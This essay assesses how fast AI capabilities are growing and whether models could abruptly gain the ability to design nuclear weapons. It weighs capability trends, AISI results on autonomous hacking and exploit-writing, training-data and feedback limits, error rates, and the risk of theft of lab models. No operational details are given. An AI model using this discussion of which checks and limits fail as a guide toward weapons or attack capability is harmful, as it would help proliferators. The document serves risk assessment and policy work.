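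Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change in 2024 was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. For three of the measures, the best description was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times faster than that of other models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Epoch found no speed-up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could have missed one. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not concentrated on such conditions.

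The three measures that accelerated depend mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much in subjects where checking is harder. This caveat matters more for weapon design than the index's exact rate of growth, because the index could rise twice as fast without any change in a skill that developers neither train nor test.

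The line is also straight partly because of the scale the index uses, and a different but equally reasonable scale might produce a curve. *General capability*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 115 and 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100. The index is good evidence that models keep passing harder tests at a regular pace, but weaker evidence that some underlying quantity called capability grows at a constant speed.

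METR, a research non-profit, measures AI performance on software tasks with a unit that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR publishes one horizon for a 50 per cent success rate and another, always much shorter, for 80 per cent. According to the website Globaia, the 50 per cent horizon has grown from about two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026.

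The measured speed of progress depends on the period and the method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for models' time horizons of about 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. A correction that METR described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used METR's 80 per cent horizons to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of about 3.6, one that doubles every 4.2 months by about 7, and one that doubles every 89 days by about 17. A shorter doubling time leaves governments less time to react, even if progress stays on trend.

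METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The latest models have reached that limit, so a sudden acceleration in 2026 might not show up in METR's data.

### From near zero to nearly solved

Progress on individual tests looks much less smooth than progress on the index that combines them, which follows from the formula for item response theory. Suppose a question has a sharpness, a, of 0.3 per index point, and ability rises by 14 points a year. A model's chance of answering correctly is about 1.5 per cent a year before its ability matches the question's difficulty, 50 per cent when they match, and 98.5 per cent a year later. A test made up of such questions would go from seeming impossible to being nearly useless in two years, because every good model would pass.

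QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Two results fourteen months apart can't show whether the rise was sudden or gradual. They also come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes corrections to errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early failures may have been due to faulty questions. Even so, it would have been bold to predict from the 5 per cent score alone that a model would solve nearly all the problems in little more than a year.

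The ARC Prize Foundation's test, ARC-AGI-3, is a better candidate for a jump. It places a model in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model at the March launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 30.2 per cent in July, about sixty times the earlier model's score. On Epoch's index, however, the newer model is 6.6 points ahead, almost exactly the 6.5 points that the general trend of 14 points a year predicts for the five and a half months between their releases.

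The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness whose memory features OpenAI had designed. Part of an apparent jump in a model's capability can therefore come from better software around it, which an outsider could add after release. A developer's tests before release give less assurance if they don't include good supporting software.

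### The cyber results of 2026

Computer security is the case closest to a dangerous capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

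AISI has strong evidence that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke from the earlier trend, but only weak evidence of how far. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. Once a model passes every task, the test can only set a lower limit on its ability. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The 4.7-month trend is fairly sturdy, since leaving out any one earlier model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

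A trend line can fit past data well and still underestimate later progress, as happened twice with these estimates. The eight-month doubling time proved too long within three months, and the estimate that replaced it proved too long soon afterwards.

AISI also ran the models on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, the models' reliability per step would be about 98.4 and 96.3 per cent respectively. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models could easily be luck, but a similarly small difference in reliability per step might separate a system that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete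 AISI's second simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI points out that an updated version of the same model can change AISI's estimate of the frontier, so a new ability can appear without a new product.

Mythos Preview's gain over Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a jump on one test but not on another. In the first test described here from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's own tests, models had to reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description. Opus 4.6 succeeded 67 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 83 per cent, a solid but ordinary improvement. In the second, models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, and the 50-step arithmetic predicts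 this pattern when a model gains the last missing ability.

Almost all of the successful Firefox attacks used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models, so those flaws don't fully explain its lead. The browser in the test also lacked some of its normal defences, so the absolute success rate is a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on real users.

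Other evidence suggests that the break was larger in security than elsewhere. On METR's software tasks, AISI calculates that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. Anthropic, using its own version of Epoch's index, found a general acceleration, with recent progress 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the data. But few of the index's tests were hard enough to measure the new model well, and the margins of error were large. METR's tests have the same weakness at that level, so the comparison is only suggestive.

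### Did anyone train for it?

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news account of the release, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a general-purpose model that turned out to be "strikingly capable" at computer security. Outsiders can't check the training data, but the claim that the skill came from general training is plausible, because much of an attacker's work is reading code closely, understanding how it fails and writing more code.

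Even if a developer never trained its model on weapon design, the model might still become good at it, if the skill followed from general ability in physics and engineering. The precedent from security is limited, though, because security is closely related to programming, the subject that developers train hardest. A program can also check whether an attack works, while nothing comparable can check a bomb design.

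AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Security experts had good reason to expect dangerous models eventually, but Mythos Preview arrived sooner than the trend implied.

### How often does technology jump?

AI has only a few years of good data, so the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in the rest of the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from the heights of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. In their example, a technology has been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at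 the old rate in five years, so it arrived 95 years early.

A jump counted as large if it represented at least 100 years of progress, and as robust if it clearly departed from any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events passed both tests, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first intercontinental missile and the SS Great Eastern, an enormous nineteenth-century ship. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, and about 1.4 per cent of new data points were jumps of this kind.

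These rates are much too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose cases that someone thought might be discontinuous. It treats them as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which looked separately at 50 technologies, estimates that about four of them, or 8 per cent, would show a large and robust jump. That estimate rests partly on a guess that a third of the apparent cases would survive closer study, and the paper says that even 8 per cent is probably too high.

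Nuclear weapons are one of the ten. The energy that explosives released per unit of weight had risen slowly for about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then released thousands of times more than the best earlier explosives. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and still over 3,000 under other reasonable assumptions. The jump nearly disappears if one measures energy per dollar instead. The researchers found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons beat TNT on that measure, though their price data were thin.

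So even the most famous discontinuity in weapons was a jump in one measure and perhaps no progress in another. The figure of 7,000 years largely reflects the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, and is very little help in estimating how quickly anyone could learn to design a bomb.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 is a closer parallel to AI. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because no aeroplane could fly that far. When an aeroplane finally had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as a ship, even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. Grace argues that people could have predicted a similar jump in the speed of missiles by watching the trends in rockets.

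Two of AI Impacts' case studies were about AI, and neither contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no such jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in the share of images mislabelled by AlexNet, the 2012 program that many people regard as the start of modern AI. But ten years is a very demanding standard in a field that moves this fast. When o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, appeared in September 2024, it beat the previous record on Epoch's index by about 6.6 points, which put it seven to ten months ahead of the earlier pace of six to eight points a year. AI Impacts would not count that as a discontinuity, but ten months would matter to a weapons inspector or a safety team, and o1-mini began the fastest period of progress so far.

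### One skill among many

The Epoch index is an average, so it would rise sharply if models suddenly became much better at everything. Apart from the step in 2024, it has risen very regularly, which is good evidence against that kind of jump. Anyone who predicts that AI will become able to design nuclear weapons through such a jump needs a reason to expect this regular growth to end.

A steady trend in a general index is much weaker evidence about a single skill than about overall capability. If an index gave equal weight to 40 tests and one score rose from 5 to 95 per cent while the others stayed the same, the index would rise by only 2.25 points. ARC-AGI-3 and the Firefox attacks show that scores on particular tasks can jump while general measures move at about their usual pace. No public index includes nuclear weapon design, so AI could get much better at it without affecting any index's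 average.

The rarity of large jumps in AI Impacts' study doesn't rule this out either. The study measured departures from existing trends, and there is no trend for a skill that models have never had. AI Impacts deliberately treats the first move away from zero separately, since it presumably happens once for everything that starts at zero.

Skills do depend on one another, though, so the average has some value as a warning. A model that couldn't do university physics or catch its own mistakes in a long calculation would be very unlikely to design a weapon. This was more reassuring when models were poor at those things. They now solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and a test that models already pass can't measure how far they are from a harder goal. The remaining gap is whatever weapon design requires beyond general mathematics and physics, and public tests don't cover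 that.

Testers could still see gradual improvement if they scored the parts of the work separately and repeated the same test on every new model. Wu and Lo's predictions relied on dividing results in this way, and in the Firefox case the ability to find flaws was visible before the ability to exploit them reliably. The NNSA and the weapons laboratories could divide weapon design into parts and grade each one. If they graded only the finished design, a model could fail every year and then pass, even though it had been improving steadily.

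## What limits a jump to weapon design in the way AI is now built?

Public tests could easily miss a sudden gain in models' ability to design nuclear weapons, so it matters whether current methods of building models allow one. A model learns from text and from feedback on its own attempts. Both are scarce for nuclear weapons, because governments keep the most useful documents secret and nobody can cheaply test a design. Sceptics also point out that models make mistakes, and that developers tend to release new models in small steps, which should give some warning.

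### Can a model work out what it has never read?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and objects to the classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA. Gault (2025) reported her criticism in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf calls it security theatre. On this view, a model that has never seen secret material won't develop nuclear weapons skills unaided.

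Anthropic replies that the classifier is there for future risks. In its account of the project, it argues that developers need to keep checking whether increasingly capable models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. Both sides could be right about today's models, but they disagree about whether a much better model could make up for the missing secrets by reasoning.

Khlaaf is very probably right that commercial models have not trained on classified weapons data. But the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment hadn't seen any either, and they still produced a design that Livermore judged credible. Secret documents are therefore not necessary for a first-generation design, at least for good physicists with time and a library. A language model has the library but may lack the physicists' ability to use it. That is a limit on reasoning rather than data, and developers are working hard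 to improve reasoning.

Her argument is much stronger for more advanced weapons. The same physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion, and a lot of manufacturing skill has never been written down, even in secret documents.

A legal case from 1979 shows how far public sources can go. Howard Morland, a journalist, interviewed scientists and government employees and wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. Zhang and Henderson describe in *AI "Born Secret"?* how the US government sued to stop publication. Its lawyers accepted that the science was in the public domain, but argued that nobody had previously disclosed certain concepts together. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government later dropped the case and the magazine published the article. Morland had pieced together an idea that the government considered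 secret, but it was well short of a design, and he could question people who knew the field. His success is therefore weaker evidence than Livermore's.

Zhang and Henderson think a court would probably also treat a model's answer as restricted data, even if the model had assembled it entirely from public sources. They want government testing to cover both open-weight models whose parameters already contain sensitive nuclear information and AI systems that do research on their own and use tools to reconstruct secrets. Khlaaf's argument offers little reassurance about the second kind, because such a system wouldn't need to have been trained on the answer.

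Developers could try to strengthen the data limit by removing nuclear information from the training text. The Frontier Model Forum considers such filtering promising but still an open research question. Filtering would presumably limit a model's knowledge of specific facts more than its ability to reason, because no company will remove physics from a model it sells to engineers.

### Problems that nobody had solved

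Khlaaf's view is close to a broader claim that language models only recombine what they have read. Open mathematics problems have become a good way to test this claim, because they have no published answers for a model to repeat. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős. In August 2026 Bloom selected 68 unsolved ones that he considered significant and difficult, and Epoch turned them into a test.

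Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each tried all 68 problems once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of mathematics papers and some software. They had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, finding a counterexample to one after 15 hours and a proof of the other after 16. The other four models solved none. The models' training data ended before anyone had solved these problems, so Astra can't have memorised the answers.

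Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October. That count covers solutions found with or without AI, but many came from a single release by OpenAI.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

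The status of these manuscripts is still uncertain. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and acknowledges that results without such a proof may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

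Astra's two solutions don't depend on any of this, because Epoch ran the test and a computer checked the proofs. They refute the claim that models can only repeat known answers. A weaker claim, that models do well when most of the ideas are already in the literature, has more support. One of ten results that OpenAI announced in August settled soficity, a question about infinite groups. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio complained that OpenAI's publicity overlooked two recent papers that had brought the answer closer. Another specialist, Andreas Thom, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary."

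But people also make discoveries by combining existing ideas. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

Whether the mathematical results count as recombination may not matter much for weapon design. A first-generation bomb draws on science that has been public for decades, so a model that could only combine published ideas might still be able to design one. The better reason for caution about the results is that the problems had exact statements and exact standards of success. An engineer has to decide which effects matter, which approximations are safe and what a workshop can make. Solving two of 68 Erdős problems is very weak evidence that a model can make such decisions.

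### Who would mark the answers?

Mathematics also suits the way developers train models, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to recognise success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes a loop in which people choose problems with checkable answers, models search a huge number of ideas and proof software checks the results. The proof checker Lean either accepts or rejects a proof (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so nobody has to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

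Nuclear weapon design has no such checker. The only conclusive test of a complete weapon is to explode it, which requires fissile material, and other governments would very likely notice. States that have tested weapons keep the detailed results secret. An AI company therefore can't have a model attempt a weapon design a million times and reward the successes.

Reinforcement learning requires feedback, since an algorithm can't reinforce a success it can't detect. Feedback on weapons is scarce because of physics, secrecy and governments' reluctance to test. AI companies can't remove any of those causes by spending more on computers, so this scarcity is probably the most durable of the limits.

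A company that used simulation in place of tests would still need the secret test results to find out where its simulation was wrong. Simulation can evaluate an engineering design quickly and cheaply, but the results are only as good as the physics and measurements behind them.

Even a fairly accurate simulation can mislead someone who searches widely. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's proposed solutions to an engineering problem works. A simulation approves every solution that works, but also 1 per cent of those that don't. For every 1,000 proposals, it approves one good solution and about ten bad ones, so only about 9 per cent of the approved solutions work. If it approved one in 10,000 of the bad solutions instead, about 91 per cent of the approved solutions would work. Epoch expects Lean to wrongly approve proofs exceedingly rarely, which is why a very wide search is useful in mathematics.

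Training against a flawed simulation can make the problem worse. The algorithm rewards output that passes the simulation, so if a certain kind of mistake reliably passes, the model will learn to make it.

The feedback argument has two weaknesses. One is that people have designed nuclear weapons without feedback from explosions, as Livermore's physicists and the designers of the Hiroshima bomb did. A test shows whether a design works, but designers don't always need one to produce a working design.

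The other weakness is that skill can carry over from subjects where checking is easy. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview became good at attacking software without specific training in it. The same may be happening in physics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 proposed a formula in particle physics, which another of its models then proved and the physicists involved verified. That formula could be checked mathematically, so the example doesn't show how well a model would do on an engineering problem that only an experiment can settle.

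A lack of feedback therefore makes it hard for a company to train a model directly in weapon design, deliberately or by accident. A model could still become able to do the work through general skill, but without feedback, the company and the user would find it hard to tell.

### Mistakes a novice can't see

Long technical work gives a model many chances to make mistakes, and a novice would struggle to notice them. Even specialists can misread what a model has done. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a senior manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, had missed. Other OpenAI researchers repeated Weil's claim before Bloom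 corrected it.

Models have improved a lot since then. A year after that mistake, an OpenAI model had produced verified solutions to several of Bloom's hardest problems. But models still make errors, and checking their work has in some ways become harder.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. The withdrawn papers are 0.4 per cent of the total, but that figure reflects only the errors that people found in a day.

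An AI proof can also be correct but nearly unreadable. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but struggled to learn anything from it. Outside experts led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge needed about a month to show that the Lean version, which a computer had checked, did not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

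OpenAI has kept private a 1,147-page proof of a later result, related to the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. A novice who got a long weapon design from a model would have no such group of experts to check it.

Alex Sanderford, who leads trust and safety policy at Anthropic, makes a similar point about biological weapons. Futurism quotes him as saying there is "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the mathematical cases support it.

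How long this limit will last depends on both the model and the user. Let e be the chance that a model's finished work contains a serious error, and d the chance that the user finds and corrects it. The chance that the final result is sound is

P(sound) = 1 − e(1 − d)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes a serious error 90 per cent of the time. A novice who catches 5 per cent of these errors gets sound work about 15 per cent of the time, while an expert who catches 80 per cent gets it 82 per cent of the time. If the model's error rate falls to 10 per cent, the novice gets sound work about 91 per cent of the time and the expert 98 per cent. Most of the expert's advantage disappears as the model improves, even though the novice gets no better at catching errors.

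So unreliable models offer only temporary protection, unless progress stops. They also offer the least protection against the actors who matter most. A threshold state has physicists who can check a model's calculations, while the amateurs whom errors would defeat almost certainly have no fissile material. Even with better models, though, an amateur who can't check a design still can't know whether it is sound.

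### One release at a time

The fourth limit is how companies release models. Several companies release a new model every few months, usually somewhat better than the last, and test each one for dangerous abilities. If models were becoming able to design weapons, a partial ability should appear in one of these releases before the full ability did, giving developers and governments time to respond.

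This argument assumes that released models are close to the best in existence, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest otherwise. In May, OpenAI found a solution to a well-known geometry problem while evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, describes testing its models on open research problems as a regular practice during development. The model behind the October manuscripts was also unreleased. Other companies have reported advances too, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions one from an unreleased research version of a rival's model.

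The public heard about these models because OpenAI wanted people to know about the mathematics. It would have good reason to keep quiet about a model that was unexpectedly good at weapon design. Outsiders therefore can't treat the lack of an announcement as evidence that no company has one.

A proliferator can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals it or provides access from inside the company. The gap between internal and public models reduces the warning governments get, but it gives developers time to test a model before the public can use it. How useful that time is depends on what they test and how much effort they put in.

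Tests can miss abilities that models already have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the main barrier to a result is often asking the right question. After OpenAI announced the August results, people found that two models already on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, could also settle the soficity question in an ordinary chat. That comparison somewhat overstates the older models' ability, because by then everyone knew that an AI model could solve the problem.

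A single attempt can easily miss a real ability too. When Epoch gave Astra extra attempts at the Erdős problems, with larger budgets, it solved three more of them, two in only one of three attempts each. If a model succeeds a third of the time, a tester who tries once will see a failure two times out of three, and one who tries five times will see only failures about 13 per cent of the time. But repeated attempts are expensive. The official test cost roughly $20,000, and Epoch needed more than $220,000 of computing across all attempts to reach five solutions. Even then, it was unclear whether Astra could solve the remaining problems, most of which it had tried only two to five times.

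Tests of a model's nuclear knowledge are harder to repeat like this, because the people who can grade the answers need security clearances. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could choose to build something similar with the NNSA. Zhang and Henderson point out that informal contacts with the government may be enough for a few large companies, but smaller developers have no clear way to get their models tested. As more developers approach the frontier, a growing share of models could be released without anyone qualified having tested their nuclear knowledge.

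Companies release models in small steps because they compete for customers, not because the technology requires it. A company could instead keep its best model to itself or skip several versions. Incremental release is still useful because each new model is a chance to notice new abilities. It makes a surprise less likely, but it only weakly limits what a model can do.

### Models inside the weapons laboratories

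Some frontier models already run where nuclear secrets are kept. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes Venado as a shared resource for the NNSA's laboratories. OpenAI had earlier said it would support the laboratories' work on nuclear security, with selective review of each use and advice from its researchers who hold security clearances.

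Running a model on a classified network does not train it on classified information. A researcher can give the model a classified document and get help with it, but the model's parameters stay the same unless someone trains it further. The exchange does not change the version that the public uses. Khlaaf's argument about public models therefore still applies, even though a weapons laboratory uses the same model.

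Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, including unique results from weapons tests, to build frontier-class models for defence and research. The laboratory expects AI to speed up the design, testing and production of weapons. The paper is a bid for support, but the government is already moving in the same direction. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that a federal programme launched in November 2025 has set 26 challenges, seven of them on nuclear weapons and national security. One plan is to have AI search the results of old weapons tests and other classified experiments, as well as unclassified research that sometimes survives only in handwritten notes or on photographic film. Herbert Lin of Stanford University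 expects AI to find interesting material there, but warns against treating it as an oracle.

A model trained on such an archive would face much weaker limits. It would have the secret data that Khlaaf says commercial models lack, and its developers could compare its answers with real test results. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a loop at the laboratories in which AI helps design simulated experiments, supercomputers run them, and the results help train the next model. This loop depends on the laboratories' specialised computers and on experienced weapons designers, who can recognise a bad answer.

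Such a model could help the United States maintain and modernise its arsenal, but it wouldn't create a new nuclear state. The states with the most to gain from a ready design can't easily copy the approach. A threshold state that has never tested a weapon has no archive of test results to train a model on, so it would have to rely on public science and its own experiments.

The larger proliferation risk from a laboratory's model is theft. People who steal a technical archive still have to find and understand the relevant documents, whereas a stolen model trained on that archive could answer their questions. A government that builds such a model would need to guard its parameters at least as carefully as the records it was trained on.

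## Would faster AI progress make a sudden jump more likely?

Some limits on AI in weapon design depend on how well models reason and how often they make mistakes, so faster progress would weaken those limits sooner. It could also make each new model a bigger improvement on the last, leave governments less time between the first warning sign and the full capability, and perhaps speed up physical work such as building an enrichment plant. Signs that AI is improving faster are strong evidence about warning time but much weaker evidence about physical work.

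### Bigger steps between models

If a developer keeps releasing models at the same interval while progress speeds up, each model improves more on the last. In the earlier 50-step example, a developer that tested one model a year would have found success rates of 0.001, 0.5 and 8 per cent in the first three years. If the error rate had halved every six months instead of every year, the success rates would have been 0.001, 8 and 53 per cent.

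A developer can avoid larger jumps between tests by testing more often. If progress doubles in speed and the developer tests twice as many models in the same period, the steps stay the same size. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Staff who tested each one would have seen three modest steps, but the public would see a single large step if the company released only the last model.

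If the pace of AI progress doubled, AI would be a year ahead of the old trend after a year, even if no single model accounted for much of the gain. This speedup could be just as dangerous as a jump, but people who track progress closely would have some chance of noticing it.

### How much warning would there be?

Suppose models can now do tasks that take a skilled person h hours, and this time horizon doubles every d months. The time T until they can do a task of H hours is

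T = d × log₂(H / h)

The Nth Country Experiment took three person-years, or about 6,000 working hours. If models start with tasks that take a person 16 hours, roughly the limit of what METR can measure reliably, the length of task they can do needs to grow by a factor of 375, or about 8.6 doublings. The table uses three doubling times from the software-task measurements discussed earlier. Its last column starts later, when models can first do a month of skilled work (about 167 hours).

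| Doubling time | From 16-hour tasks to a 6,000-hour task | From one-month tasks to a 6,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 60 months | 36 months |
| 4 months | 34 months | 21 months |
| 89 days | 25 months | 15 months |

If governments treated one-month tasks as their warning sign, the last column would show how much warning they had. A response that took 18 months to agree on and carry out would be ready 18 months early at the slowest rate of progress, three months early at the middle rate and three months late at the fastest.

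The length of the task matters much less than the doubling time. Livermore's physicists had to learn a field that a model's training data already covers, so the equivalent task for a model may be shorter. Cutting it from three person-years to one would remove only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the middle rate. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven would add 26 months.

The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total would fall from 34 months to about 24. If each took 10 per cent longer, the total would rise to about 50. The essay *METR Time Horizons* includes one trend with a doubling every 3.5 months and another in which progress returns to the old seven-month rate by the end of 2026.

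These figures show only how strongly the answer depends on the rate of progress, and they don't forecast when AI could design a bomb. The measured tasks are mostly software, where a program can often check the result, and nobody has good measurements of tasks that take weeks or years. The horizons are also for a 50 per cent success rate, which is of limited use to someone who can't tell a sound design from a faulty one. But a threshold state wouldn't have to wait for a model that could do the whole job alone, because its physicists could give AI parts of the work much sooner.

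In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that some tentative extrapolations for science in general have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. A three-month project takes about 500 hours, so a model that could do one would still be 3.6 doublings, or about 14 months at the middle rate, short of the Livermore physicists' task.

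### Could AI speed up its own development?

All of these times would get shorter if AI systems took over much of the research that improves them. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the argument of Tom Davidson, who studies this possibility at the research organisation Forethought. He thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be responsible for the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose models matched those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of models could help design the next.

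One estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, is that AI progress could become two to 20 times as fast. At 20 times the pace, the 34 months in the table would shrink to about seven weeks. Davidson's own estimates include a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year. He worries that progress would be fastest just when the most extreme risks from AI were emerging and people most needed time to respond.

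But a million extra researchers would not make progress a million times faster, because they would have to share the computers on which they test ideas, and the easiest improvements would run out first. *The Economist* expects limits on the speed of progress, at least at first, in an article that Mint republished as *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. It points out that developing a model also involves engineering, finding new data and checking that the model is safe, and that some of these jobs are harder to automate than others.

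By 2026 AI was clearly doing some of this work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Two points are too few to show how the trend will continue. A straight line through them reaches about 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90 per cent in February 2027.

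The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast models improve. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar objection in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, where he argued that the evidence Anthropic published in June showed only that people were writing code faster and that they remained in control.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI research because, as it wrote in its summary, a substantial acceleration could lead to extreme and risky capabilities appearing suddenly.

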